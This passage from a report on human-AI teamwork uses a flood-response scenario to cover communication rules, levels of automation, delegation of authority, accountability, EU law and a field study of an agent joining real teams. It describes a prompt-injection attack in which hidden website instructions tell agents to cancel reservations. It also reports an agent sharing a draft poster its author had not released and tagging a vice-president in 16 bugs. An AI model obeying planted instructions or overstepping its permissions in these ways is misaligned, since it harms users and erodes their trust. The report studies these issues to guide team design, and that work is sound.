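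Tambe extends the rule to uncertain news. If δ (delta) is the probability that the event ends the step, and Cn is the cost of a false alarm, the agent announces the end of the step only if δ × τ × Cmt > Cc + (1 − δ) × Cn. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the report about the bridge is true, and wrongly canceling the departure would waste 40 minutes. The left side is 9 and the right side is 27, so the planner shouldn't cancel. It can instead send a "threat" message, such as "The south bridge may be closed. I am checking." This has no false-alarm cost in Tambe's model, but it is less useful than a definite message. Here it is still worth sending if the team loses less than 2 minutes because the message is vague.

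In a test with four helicopter pilots under six sets of conditions, the agents that used the rule completed their mission every time. Agents that always communicated also did, but sent at least ten times as many messages. Agents that wrote only when the stakes were high got stuck on the way or at the battle position. In a second simulation, with transport helicopters, the agents that sent the fewest messages managed with one or two, but failed when Tambe made the transports arrive late.

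These teams had up to sixteen members, but all were programs that followed the same rules. STEAM also assumes that teammates in the same place can perceive the same things. If the planner assumed that the nurse had received the police notice too, it might set τ at 5%, calculate an expected loss of 4.5 minutes, and say nothing. An agent should therefore assume that people don't know something unless it has evidence that they do.

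The cost figures are also a problem, because a minute on a ventilator isn't equivalent to a minute spent reading. In STEAM, the designers supply the costs, and the rule measures them for the team as a whole. The hospital staff and the residents' representatives may disagree about how bad a late bus is, and whoever sets that figure determines which information the planner withholds.

### Can an agent be a party to a commitment?

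Critics of the word "teammate" can accept all these rules and still deny that the planner acts together with anyone. Ben Shneiderman worried that such words overstate what machines can do. Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as team members.

Gilbert's theory suggests a deeper objection. Marta can rebuke José, and he may care about what she thinks of him. The planner can write an apology, but it has no job or friendship to lose, and it will never be the patient in an ambulance with a dying battery. If its provider replaces the model at 9:50, it is unclear who made the commitment at 9:30. A nurse who reads "I promise to tell you about any change" might also stop checking the route herself, even though the promise doesn't make the planner more reliable.

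Defenders of the word usually rely on a thinner account of joint action. For Bratman, a state counts as an intention largely because of its role in planning. An agent that looks for means, rules out conflicting options and adjusts to others has a state that fills much of that role, though Bratman was writing about people and says that not all agents plan in this way. Levesque and colleagues explicitly let their pronouns refer to robots. The National Academies committee defends the word without claiming that AI systems are like humans, and considers it misleading to give them human-like features. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell’Anna and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as distinct team members. Its 24 guidelines include sharing the initiative on interdependent tasks, but also correcting agents that stray from the team's goals. The evidence for the guidelines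 comes from earlier studies and the opinions of 25 experts, so it doesn't show that teams that follow them do better.

The fact that agents fall short of a full joint commitment doesn't decide the debate for either side, because many people fall short too. According to Levesque and colleagues, a joint commitment doesn't exist if one party suspects the other's goals, or even believes that the other is suspicious. If one nurse suspects that a residents' representative is exaggerating the need for buses, the team has no joint commitment by this definition, even without any AI agents. The two sides still disagree about whether an intention is only a pattern of planning and behavior or also requires someone who understands the goal and cares about it, and the bridge example can't settle that disagreement.

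#### Novices and search dogs

In 2004, Gary Klein and colleagues described the "basic compact" that joint activity depends on, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals, make coordination easier for the others, and prevent it from breaking down. Members sometimes have to put their own short-term goals aside, and they should repair misunderstandings they notice. The compact is broader than the duty to inform, so the planner should ask about the batteries even if nobody has declared that they depend on travel time.

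*Human-Agent Team Dynamics*, a review of 101 articles, notes that Klein and colleagues imagined future agents as something like novice workers. A team can work with a trainee nurse who doesn't understand the whole plan if someone checks her work. The comparison helps in deciding how much to check, but it is limited because the trainee can usually tell when a task is beyond her ability, and her career depends on learning.

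The National Academies committee prefers to compare AI systems with working animals. It suggests that animals can predict what a person will do (a theory of behavior) but can't reason about what the person believes (a theory of mind). A search dog can find someone under rubble without knowing that the rescue plan has changed. Its handler knows this and takes over the duty to inform, so the team works even though the dog has made no commitment.

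The comparison fails because a dog's abilities don't suggest that it understands the plan. The planner writes fluent messages about ventilators, so people may assume it has thought about batteries. The committee describes a three-member drone crew whose synthetic teammate could communicate in restricted English but didn't anticipate what its human teammates needed to know. They had to ask for the information, which delayed their work. They also gradually adopted the agent's habits, until coordination broke down across the crew.

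#### The team as an agent

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can itself be an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. This is hard to do. Suppose the three human groups agree that the team should evacuate if the road will flood and the patients can survive the move, and otherwise stay.

| | Will the road flood? | Can the patients survive the move? | Evacuate? |
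|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital staff | Yes | No | No |
| Residents' representatives | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each group is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for evacuating and rejects the evacuation. The team could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. It would then evacuate, even though two of the three groups opposed it. In that sense, the decision belongs to the team and can't be inferred from what most members concluded.

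On this view, the planner could contribute to what the team believes and does without having intentions of its own, much as the voting procedure does. But Bratman doubts that people who share an intention usually form a group with a mind, because a mind needs many connected beliefs and goals, and they may share only a few. A team that exists for one flood may have too few. Calling the team an agent also doesn't help it decide who should tell the nurse about the bridge.

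### Rules that hold on either view

The planner has a duty to inform its partners on all three views, though for different reasons. On Gilbert's view, it would owe them the message; on Bratman's, the message would be a means to a common end; and on Shneiderman's, informing people would be a requirement on a piece of equipment, as it is for a smoke detector. The planner should report when an agreed step has succeeded, failed or become pointless, say what this changes for the next step, and repeat the message until the people who depend on it confirm. It might write: "South bridge closed. The hill road takes 35 minutes, not 25. Will your equipment last?"

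People should also inform the agents. If the engineer learns about the bridge first and tells only her colleagues, the planner will keep sending ambulances there. That would harm patients, so she should tell the planner even if her silence wouldn't wrong it.

An agent shouldn't replace a shared goal on its own, even if the new goal seems better. It can change the steps within limits the team agreed on beforehand, such as choosing any route under 30 minutes. With that limit, the planner would have had to ask before using the hill road, and the nurse would have had a chance to mention the batteries.

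Agreed steps should also have an expiry time. Levesque and colleagues assume that members can always establish a mutual belief eventually, but a phone network may fail during a flood. They mention an expiry date as one way to handle this problem. The team could agree that if the ambulances haven't confirmed a crossing by 10:15, everyone will treat the bridge as closed and the nurse will pack for the hill road. This agreement works even if the planner crashes.

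The team should check what an agent does rather than rely on its promise. It can give the planner twenty practice cases in which only the planner learns that a step has failed, and count how often the planner tells the right people in time. An agent that stays silent one time in eight would still pass all twenty about 7% of the time, so the team should keep the expiry times even after a perfect score. The team also needs a named person who is accountable for the planner, since rebuking the planner itself may change nothing.

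## Who may decide what, and who answers for the result?

The planner may choose any route under 30 minutes by itself, but it must ask before using a longer one. The flood-response team needs limits like this for everything an agent could decide, from reserving a bus to closing a road. It also needs to know who will answer for each decision, because an agent can't pay compensation or face a patient's family.

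### Levels of automation

In 1978, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table applies their levels to the choice of an ambulance route.

| Level | What the planner does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so a person chooses the route |
| 2 | Lists every possible route |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
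| 5 | Uses the recommended route if a person approves it |
| 6 | Uses it unless a person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Uses it and then tells a person |
| 8 | Uses it and tells a person only if someone asks |
| 9 | Uses it and decides whether to tell anyone |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores people |

The step from Level 5 to Level 6 matters a great deal for a busy team. If a nurse is treating a patient and misses the planner's message, the ambulance won't be sent at Level 5 but will be at Level 6.

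One level for a whole agent is too coarse, because the same agent does several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions that can each have their own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The planner could collect road closures and calculate travel times at Level 7. For patients on ventilators, it could recommend a route (Level 4) and send it to the drivers only after a doctor approves (Level 5). For a bus full of healthy residents, it could choose the route at Level 6.

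Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing it. A doctor who no longer plans routes has to watch for the planner's mistakes instead, which may be harder.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, shows the effect in an experiment where each participant supervised four simulated drones that looked for soldiers along possible convoy routes. The 41 people in the analysis completed four five-minute missions, each at a different level. In the "manual" mission, the drones found targets but left people to classify them as friendly, enemy or neutral. In the "advice" mission, the drones suggested a classification, and in the "consent" mission, they selected one for the person to confirm. In the "veto" mission, they classified targets themselves, and people could correct them afterwards. The veto mission is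 Level 7 on the older scale because the drones didn't wait for a veto.

People classified more targets correctly in the consent and veto missions, with less stress and a lower workload. But as the level of automation rose, more of them left the drones' wrong labels uncorrected, with the most doing so in the veto mission. People also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed than in the manual mission.

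These results are compatible because the drones found and correctly labeled 22 of 26 targets without help. A person could do nothing in the veto mission and still score about 85%, so a high team score doesn't show that anyone was supervising. The researchers excluded six people whose trust in the drones was unusually high or low, and who may supervise differently from the rest.

Participants rated the advice mission the least effective (3.3 out of 5) and the consent mission the most effective (4.1). Advice may have annoyed them because they had to read a suggestion and still select the classification themselves.

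#### Changing the level as conditions change

Under adjustable autonomy, an agent's level of autonomy can change while the team works. For example, the planner might choose bus routes by itself unless the forecaster's latest update is more than 20 minutes old, in which case it would ask for approval.

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) says that the main difficulty is knowing what to adjust and when, because a change can affect the whole team in ways that are hard to predict. If the forecaster fails at midnight and the planner starts asking for approval, a doctor may get twenty requests at her busiest moment, and drivers may wait for an approval that nobody knows they have to give. The team should agree beforehand on the conditions for each change, and the planner should announce when its level changes and who now has to approve its routes.

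The review by Wang and colleagues describes a related method called conditional delegation. People and an agent agree on the cases in which the agent is trustworthy, and the agent hands all other cases to people. The forecaster could issue river warnings directly but send any forecast about the stream behind the hospital to an engineer, since it has a poor record there.

### Coactive design

Levels of autonomy describe how much an agent does alone, but not what it needs from others. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues called these levels "incomplete and insufficient" for designing complex human-machine teams. Their alternative, coactive design, starts from who depends on whom.

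A member depends on others when it lacks knowledge, skills or resources that a task requires. A dependency is hard if the task can't succeed without help. For example, the planner can't choose a safe route for ventilator patients unless a nurse tells it how long the batteries last. A dependency is soft if help would only improve the result. An engineer could tell the planner which lanes usually flood first, but it can plan without this.

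Help creates new dependencies. In the 2014 paper's example, a blind person depends on a guide dog to find the way, and the dog then depends on the person to tell it where to go. Similarly, once the planner relies on the nurse's battery figure, the nurse needs the planner to tell her when the journey becomes longer. Coactive design therefore requires that members can observe one another's work, predict what others will do next, and direct them when necessary.

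An interdependence analysis shows where help is needed. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (2023) applies the method to a humanoid robot and marks each ability with a color. Green means that the ability generally works well, yellow that it is less than fully reliable, orange that it isn't good enough for the task, and red that it is missing. This table applies the colors to the ambulance route.

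| What the decision requires | Planner | Best person to help |
|---|---|---|
| Travel times | Green | Engineer (yellow) |
| Whether the bridge is open | Yellow | Engineer (green) |
| How long the batteries last | Red | Nurse (green) |
| Whether a patient can survive a rough road | Red | Doctor (yellow) |

If the team simply put "route planning" at Level 6, the planner could send an ambulance without knowing the facts in the last two rows. Based on the analysis, it would probably be better to let the planner choose the route only after the nurse has entered the battery time and the doctor has ruled out unsuitable roads.

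*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) turns the colors into scores, from 3 for green to 0 for red, and adds them up for each member. The totals are easy to compare but can hide a red. An agent with three yellows scores 6, and so does an agent with two greens and a red, although the second can't do the task alone. The team should look for reds before it compares totals.

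Most of the evidence for coactive design comes from robotics. Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest in which 26 teams controlled simulated disaster-response robots. Their team came first, but we can't tell from the contest how much the method contributed, since the teams also differed in skill and software.

### When should an agent act, and when should it ask?

Even with good limits, an agent will face decisions that nobody anticipated. It then needs a rule for weighing the disruption of asking a question against the harm a mistake could do.

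Suppose the planner is 95% sure that a route is right. A right decision gains 10 points. Asking a person makes the decision 99% reliable but uses time and attention worth 2 points. Whether the planner should ask depends on how many points an error loses.

| | Acting alone | Asking first |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs 300 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = **−5.5** | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 300 − 2 = **4.9** |
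| An error costs 20 | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = **8.5** | 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 − 2 = **7.7** |

The planner should ask about an ambulance whose batteries might run out (a penalty of 300) but act alone if the worst result is a late bus (a penalty of 20).

The general rule follows from subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking. Let p be the chance that the agent is right, q the chance that the decision is right after it asks, G the gain, L the loss from an error, and c the cost of asking. The agent should ask if:

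**(q − p) × (G + L) > c**

In this example, asking improves reliability by 0.04, so the planner should ask whenever an error would lose more than 40 points. This rule applies only if the decision can wait for an answer. It also leaves out a third option, doing nothing, which scores 0 here if waiting is harmless. In the ambulance case, doing nothing would then be better than acting alone.

#### How overconfidence breaks the rule

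The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose the planner assigns 99% confidence to its ambulance route, but routes like this one are right only 95% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 6.9 and asking 4.9, so it acts. The true value of acting is −5.5, so its overconfidence leaves the team 10.4 points worse off than if it had asked.

Higher stakes don't correct this mistake. If the planner believes it is already as reliable as the person's answer, q − p is zero and it will never ask, however large the penalty for an error. The rule is also most sensitive to the planner's confidence when errors are most serious. With a penalty of 20, the planner should ask if its confidence is below about 92.3%, but with a penalty of 300, the threshold is about 98.4%. An agent would need thousands of past cases to tell 98% from 99% reliably, and a team that forms for one flood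 won't have them.

The planner should therefore take p from its record on similar routes, not from its confidence in this one. For decisions that could kill someone and can't be undone, the team should require approval regardless of the agent's confidence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, applies a similar principle to failures. It suggests that an agent may automatically reassign a failed task if the failure is reversible, but should stop or call a person if the task is critical and irreversible.

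Agents may also ask for clarification too rarely because people dislike interruptions. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* that asking can improve the work over time even if people like it less in the moment. If developers train an agent on users' immediate ratings, it may learn not to ask. The team can check for this in exercises by counting how often the planner should have asked but didn't.

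A new agent can start with tight limits and gain wider ones as its record grows. Tomašev and colleagues call this graduated authority, and it fits employees' view that an AI teammate must earn its autonomy. But the planner's record with buses shouldn't earn it authority over ventilator patients, because the two tasks require different knowledge.

### Passing authority along a chain

An agent may also delegate part of its task to another agent. Delegating a task includes giving limited authority to carry it out, so each handover raises the question of how much authority to give.

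Suppose the city's emergency office authorizes the planner to reserve buses. The planner delegates part of the search to the city's transport agent, which contacts a bus company's booking agent.

| Agent | Authority comes from | What it may reserve | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Emergency office | Up to 12 buses | 6 a.m. |
| Transport agent | Planner | Up to 4 of those buses | 11 p.m. |
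| Booking agent | Transport agent | Up to 2 of those, with wheelchair ramps | 10 p.m. |

Authority can only shrink along this chain, a rule that Tomašev and colleagues call privilege attenuation. If the booking agent asks for twenty buses at midnight, the reservation system should refuse, whatever the agent writes in its message. An attacker who takes over the booking agent can then misuse at most two reservations.

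The DeepMind researchers propose enforcing this with digital passes called delegation capability tokens. A pass gives access to a resource under certain conditions. Anyone who hands it on can add conditions, such as an earlier expiry time, but the cryptography prevents them from removing any. A pass could let an agent read a list of reservations but not change it.

The passes don't automatically limit the total. The planner could give each of three agents a pass for 12 buses, and together they could reserve 36, even though no pass exceeds the planner's own limit. The reservation system therefore has to count the total number of buses that the planner and all its helpers have reserved.

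Sometimes the team must withdraw authority before it expires. If an agent behaves suspiciously, Tomašev and colleagues would cancel its passes and every pass that came from them. But the cancellation must reach the systems that check the passes, and the phone network may fail during a flood. If each pass lasts only 30 minutes, an agent whose cancellation doesn't get through can act for at most another half hour. However, agents that behave properly must then renew their passes all night, and may lose them when the network fails.

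#### Valid authority and bad instructions

An agent can stay within its authority and still cause harm. Suppose the bus company's website contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to cancel all other reservations. If the transport agent follows them, the attacker has used the agent's valid pass without stealing it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. A pass that allows reservations but not cancellations would block this attack.

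Meaning can also get lost without an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. If the emergency office wants buses for patients who can't climb steps, but the planner asks only for "four buses", the agents further down may supply buses that the patients can't board. An agent should question an ambiguous request even if the request breaks no rule.

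The same paper proposes "liability firebreaks" to keep responsibility from disappearing in a long chain. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. An agent has no money of its own, so its acceptance of liability means something only if a company or public body has agreed to pay. The flood-response team would do better to stop the chain after the booking agent and have a person authorize any further step.

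This is a proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. Tomašev and colleagues also describe how current standards fall short of it. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, has no built-in way to restrict an agent to certain operations within a tool. AP2, a standard for payments by agents, comes closer because a principal can sign a mandate that caps what an agent spends, but it provides no way to check whether the agent did the work properly.

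#### Who is presenting the pass?

A pass is of little use if nobody knows which agent is presenting it, or for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked credentials, which identify the user, identify the agent, and record what the user has delegated to it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a report by the OpenID Foundation, recommends that agents acting for a person use their own identity instead of posing as that person. The bus company's records would then show "planner, for the emergency office" and not just the name of the official who switched the agent on.

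This would supply the principal that the Agent Card leaves out, but one operator could still create many identities to make a claim look popular. The flood-response team has only three agents of its own, so it can keep a short list of their identities and principals and treat every other agent as unknown.

#### Agents that give people tasks

Authority can also pass from an agent to a person, as when the planner assigns drivers to buses. Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking automated management in ride-hailing and logistics to stress and worse jobs. They suggest that agents should sometimes assign work to a group or go through a qualified person. The planner could ask the bus company's shift manager for six drivers, since she knows who has been driving since morning. Drivers should also be able to refuse an unsafe trip without lowering their score in the planner's records.

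### When principals disagree

So far each agent has had one set of instructions. But the groups in the flood-response team share the planner and can want different things from it.

At 8:30 p.m. the engineers tell the planner to clear the hospital road from 9:00 so that pump trucks can reach the embankment. The hospital staff tell it to reserve the same road for ambulances until 10:00. The planner can't do both. The team could settle such conflicts in several ways.

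| Rule | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of authority | The engineers rank highest on roads, so the pump trucks get the road at 9:00. | They may not know what a delay does to the patients. |
| Vote | The residents' representatives side with the engineers, who win by 8 to 4. | Most voters face less risk than the patients do. |
| Veto for those at risk | The hospital staff block the change. | Residents near the embankment are also at risk and could block the ambulances. |
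| Escalation | The emergency director hears both groups and decides. | She may be busy or out of reach. |

A ranking is the fastest of these rules, and AI developers already use one. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, describes how to train models to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and a user's above text from outside tools. This ranking helps models resist instructions hidden on a website, but it can't settle a conflict between two users of equal rank. A ranking by subject works better for the team. The engineers decide whether a road is safe, and the doctors decide whether a patient can travel. The hospital road is difficult because it involves both subjects.

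A vote suits choices in which everyone has a similar stake, such as which of two equally safe shelters to open first. It is a poor way to decide about the hospital road, because the disagreement is partly about who should bear a risk. Giving experts' votes more weight doesn't solve this, since being right more often about water levels doesn't entitle someone to decide how much danger a patient should accept. The agents shouldn't vote, because if each group had its own voting agent, a group could gain influence by adding another.

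A veto protects a minority, but it also favors inaction, which is dangerous when a river is rising. If the hospital staff veto the trucks and the residents' representatives veto the ambulances, the road may stand empty while the water rises. The team could limit each veto to a ten-minute pause, during which the group that used it must suggest an alternative or call the director.

Escalation works only if the team has prepared for it. The members need to know the director's name, her deputy's name, how long she has to answer, and what happens if neither replies. The director could also come from outside the team. Hughes and Habli call this an external manager. An external manager has less reason to favor one of the groups but knows less about their work.

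For the flood-response team, it makes sense to start with the ranking by subject, give people whose lives are at risk a short veto, and send any remaining conflict to the director. While the planner waits for the director's decision, it should tell both groups about the conflict and avoid any step it can't undo. It shouldn't invent a compromise, such as clearing the road at 9:30, which might be too late for the embankment and too early for half of the patients. The planner's log should show whose instruction it followed, so that a group can see if it regularly favors another.

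The groups may also disagree about when the planner should ask. If the engineers think a wrong route loses 20 points and the hospital staff think it loses 300, the planner should act under the first figure and ask under the second, because the act-or-ask threshold is 40. The planner can use the higher figure, since an unnecessary question loses only 2 points. But if every group exaggerates its figures, the questions will overwhelm whoever has to answer them, so the groups should agree on the figures before the flood season.

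Groups that demand "human control" may mean different things by it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, studied 2,733 posts and comments from two new Reddit communities, almost all written within about a week. People who ran their own agents with a program called OpenClaw mostly wrote about permissions, reliability and costs. In a community about Moltbook, a social network for agents, discussions of control focused more on legitimacy, identity and trust. The comparison is rough because a program grouped the discussions into only three broad topics and one researcher interpreted them. But the engineers may be satisfied once the planner can't exceed its permissions, while the residents' representatives may also want to know who gave it the right to choose their streets.

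### Who answers when something goes wrong?

Suppose the planner sends an ambulance down a lane that has just flooded, and the patient dies. The forecaster had used readings from a blocked gauge, and an engineer had missed the alert about it. The family will want to know who is responsible.

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people for a machine's actions only if they could control it and foresee what it would do. When a machine's behavior changes as it learns, its makers and operators may be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that blaming them would be unfair, and blaming the machine makes little sense, so there may be nobody to hold responsible.

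One reply is that people are responsible for using an unpredictable machine at all. A hospital manager who lets the planner route ventilator patients without testing it can't excuse himself by saying that nobody could have predicted the lane. But this reply is weaker if the team tested the planner carefully and kept it within sensible limits, but was unlucky. Another reply is that the law can make a company pay for harm without proof of fault, as it often does with defective products. The family would then get compensation, though perhaps not the apology or explanation they want.

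*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the University of York, makes the problem more manageable by distinguishing the four kinds of responsibility in this table.

| Kind | Question | Possible answer in the ambulance case |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Whose duty was it? | The engineer on duty had to check gauge alerts. |
| Causal | Whose action or failure contributed? | The forecaster, the planner and the engineer all did. |
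| Legal liability | Who must pay or face a penalty? | Perhaps the city or the planner's provider. |
| Moral | Who deserves blame? | Perhaps a manager who ignored earlier reports of blocked gauges, or nobody. |

An agent can be part of the cause without deserving blame, and a city can owe compensation even if no employee behaved badly. The last row of the table may still be empty, so the table doesn't refute Matthias, but the other rows can be filled even then. The team can settle the first row before the flood by writing down who checks the gauges, who approves routes for ventilator patients, and who may switch off the planner.

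#### The person who takes the blame

People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers from the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots reacted wrongly. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automated flying had given them little practice in handling such a situation.

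Putting a person's name on every decision to close a responsibility gap can create a moral crumple zone. If a nurse has ten minutes to check and approve forty of the planner's routes, her signature makes her easy to blame but does little for the patients. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn against adding people to delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

Operators can still be to blame. A doctor who had the evidence and enough time, but approved a route without reading it, had control. Before the team puts someone's name on a decision, it should check that the person can see the evidence, has time to consider it, and can refuse without getting into trouble. If any of these is missing, whoever set up the process that way should answer for the result.

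### Can one reviewer answer for many agents?

Managers have long asked how many workers one person can supervise, a number they call the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues say that finding the equivalent for AI agents is crucial, but that it depends on the task and the consequences of an error. Rebensky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which operators did better with two drones than with one but struggled with three or more. Those figures don't show how many planners a hospital doctor can supervise, because one agent may produce more decisions than ten others.

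The team should therefore count decisions. If its three agents together produce 60 decisions an hour and each decision takes three minutes to check, each hour of their work needs three hours of checking. If the act-or-ask rule sends only 12 of the 60 to a person, checking takes 36 minutes, which one reviewer can manage. But requests often arrive together. If a broken gauge casts doubt on 40 routes at once, the reviewer would need two hours to check them, so the team needs a second reviewer on call and a rule about which routes to check first.

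The reviewer also has to find the errors. In the act-or-ask example, asking raised reliability from 95% to 99%, which requires her to catch four out of five errors without rejecting any good routes. If she is tired and catches only half, the decision is 97.5% reliable, and when an error loses the team 300 points, asking gains only 0.25 points. If she approves everything, asking leaves the team 7.5 points worse off than letting the planner act alone, because the question deducts points and no errors are caught.

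People who receive constant alarms stop paying attention to them, and too many approval requests can have the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend making approval quick for routine decisions and more demanding for uncertain ones. For a ventilator patient, the planner could require the doctor to enter the battery time herself before the "approve" button works, which she can't do without looking at the case.

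Reviewers may also forget how to do the work they review. If the planner chooses every ordinary route for two years, the engineers will get only the hardest cases and have little recent practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving people tasks an agent could do, to maintain their skills. The flood-response team could do this in exercises and plant errors in them to test its reviewers, as it does to test the critic.

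One person can therefore be responsible for supervising many agents, which includes setting their limits, arranging tests and switching them off. But nobody can honestly answer for each of hundreds of decisions in a night. The doctor should answer for the routes she approved, and the supervisor for letting the planner choose the others alone.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that dispatch emergency services or prioritize calls for them. That list would probably cover a planner that decides which patients get an ambulance first, but it is less clear whether it covers the forecaster.

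The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. As far as is appropriate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
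- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 adds that the organization using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is some protection against moral crumple zones, because a nurse with no time and no power to refuse wouldn't meet that standard. But the Act doesn't specify how many agents one person may oversee. It requires at least two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces.

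These duties don't apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

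The team should decide before these dates what a safe halt would mean for the planner. A "stop" button that canceled every trip could leave patients in the street. Buses and ambulances already on the road should instead keep their last confirmed routes, the planner should send out no new ones, and a human dispatcher should take over with a printed list of where each vehicle is going.

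## What happened when an AI teammate joined working teams?

Much of the evidence comes from strangers who worked with an AI agent for a few minutes or hours. Colleagues who share a manager, a backlog and years of habits may react differently. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when developers added an agent called Team Agent to more than 20 existing teams at a large technology company. The paper doesn't name the company, but all sixteen authors work at Google.

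The teams included researchers, product staff and technical support. Over five months, people and the agent produced more than 41,000 turns of conversation, including over 11,000 responses from the agent. The study also included interviews with 17 people from 11 of the teams in June and July 2026. Each team had its own copy of the agent, so the study covers several people working with one agent, not with several agents.

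### What Team Agent could see and do

Team Agent had its own account, much like a new employee. It could take part in group chats, edit shared documents, work with code and file bug reports. People could call on it by name, but it could also act without being asked.

| Kind of work | On request | On its own initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | Add a comment to a report | File a report based on a chat |
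| Meetings | Send someone the background documents ten minutes beforehand | Schedule a meeting that a chat seemed to call for |
| Communication | Summarize what someone missed | Suggest that people continue a stray discussion elsewhere |
| Information | Explain the steps for releasing a product | Turn a brainstorming chat into a document |
| Project monitoring | Write down what the team learned from fixing a fault | Point out work that departs from earlier decisions |

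Everyone on a team signed a consent agreement before the agent joined. An administrator chose which folders and documents the agent could open by default, and members could change its access to individual files. The agent was supposed to start private chats only with people on an approved list. Its context for the group chat excluded anything people told it privately, and tagging a message, document or bug "#NoAgent" kept the agent from reading it.

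People mostly used Team Agent for background coordination work, and one called it a "lifesaver". When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it found one that an engineer had shared before a month of chat buried it, and the lead approved the document. Team Agent also found a fault in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. In a channel with 1,500 members, it persuaded two people who were filling the screen with messages to move to a side thread.

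### Old notes, 16 bugs and a draft poster

Many of the problems came from habits that nobody had written down. Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current, so it cited outdated or speculative notes as if they were settled. It also mistook differences between successive versions of a document for contradictions. One morning, developers found notifications about many comments it had made, and checking them took time from their own work.

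Team Agent also tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, although this person's role in the organization didn't include fixing bugs. The flood-response team could make the same mistake by letting the planner copy the emergency director on every route change. She might then miss a message that needs her decision.

In the most personal case, a colleague asked how a draft poster in a team folder was going. Its author said it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show it. Team Agent then posted the link, although the author didn't want anyone to see the poster yet. The agent had permission to open the file but not to share it. The "#NoAgent" tag might have helped, but only if the author had foreseen the problem. A safer rule for the flood-response team would be that only a draft's author may share it, even if others can read it.

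Team Agent kept private and group chats strictly separate, so it couldn't use anything it was told in private when it worked in the group, whereas a good program manager can act on something they hear in confidence without repeating it. Some teams, though, shared one memory across several chats, and people worried that information from 20 colleagues would reach 1,500. One person moved sensitive conversations about hiring to a chat without the agent.

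The agent also misread disagreements. When two colleagues were happily debating in a chat, it offered to arrange a meeting that neither wanted, and they had to decline. Some people complained that it wrote too much. If each response counts as one turn, it took about 27% of the turns overall, less than the 30% cap discussed earlier. Its share may have been higher in some chats, but a cap wouldn't have prevented the unwanted offer of a meeting.

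One participant described a "bystander effect". When Team Agent replied to a request for help, colleagues assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and stayed silent, even if the reply was useless. This would be especially dangerous in a flood. If a nurse asks for another ventilator and the planner adds a thumbs-up, an engineer who knows where to find one may not answer. The planner should acknowledge such a request only by saying who will handle it, or that nobody has taken it on yet.

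### A friend, a tool or an intern?

The developers had instructed Team Agent to be friendly and sociable, which some participants liked and others didn't. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, and a member of that team trusted it more because of its social manner. Another participant was uncomfortable that it seemed to be trying to become a friend. A third wanted no praise or excitement from it. No single manner had suited everyone in the persona experiments either, but here colleagues had to share the same agent every day.

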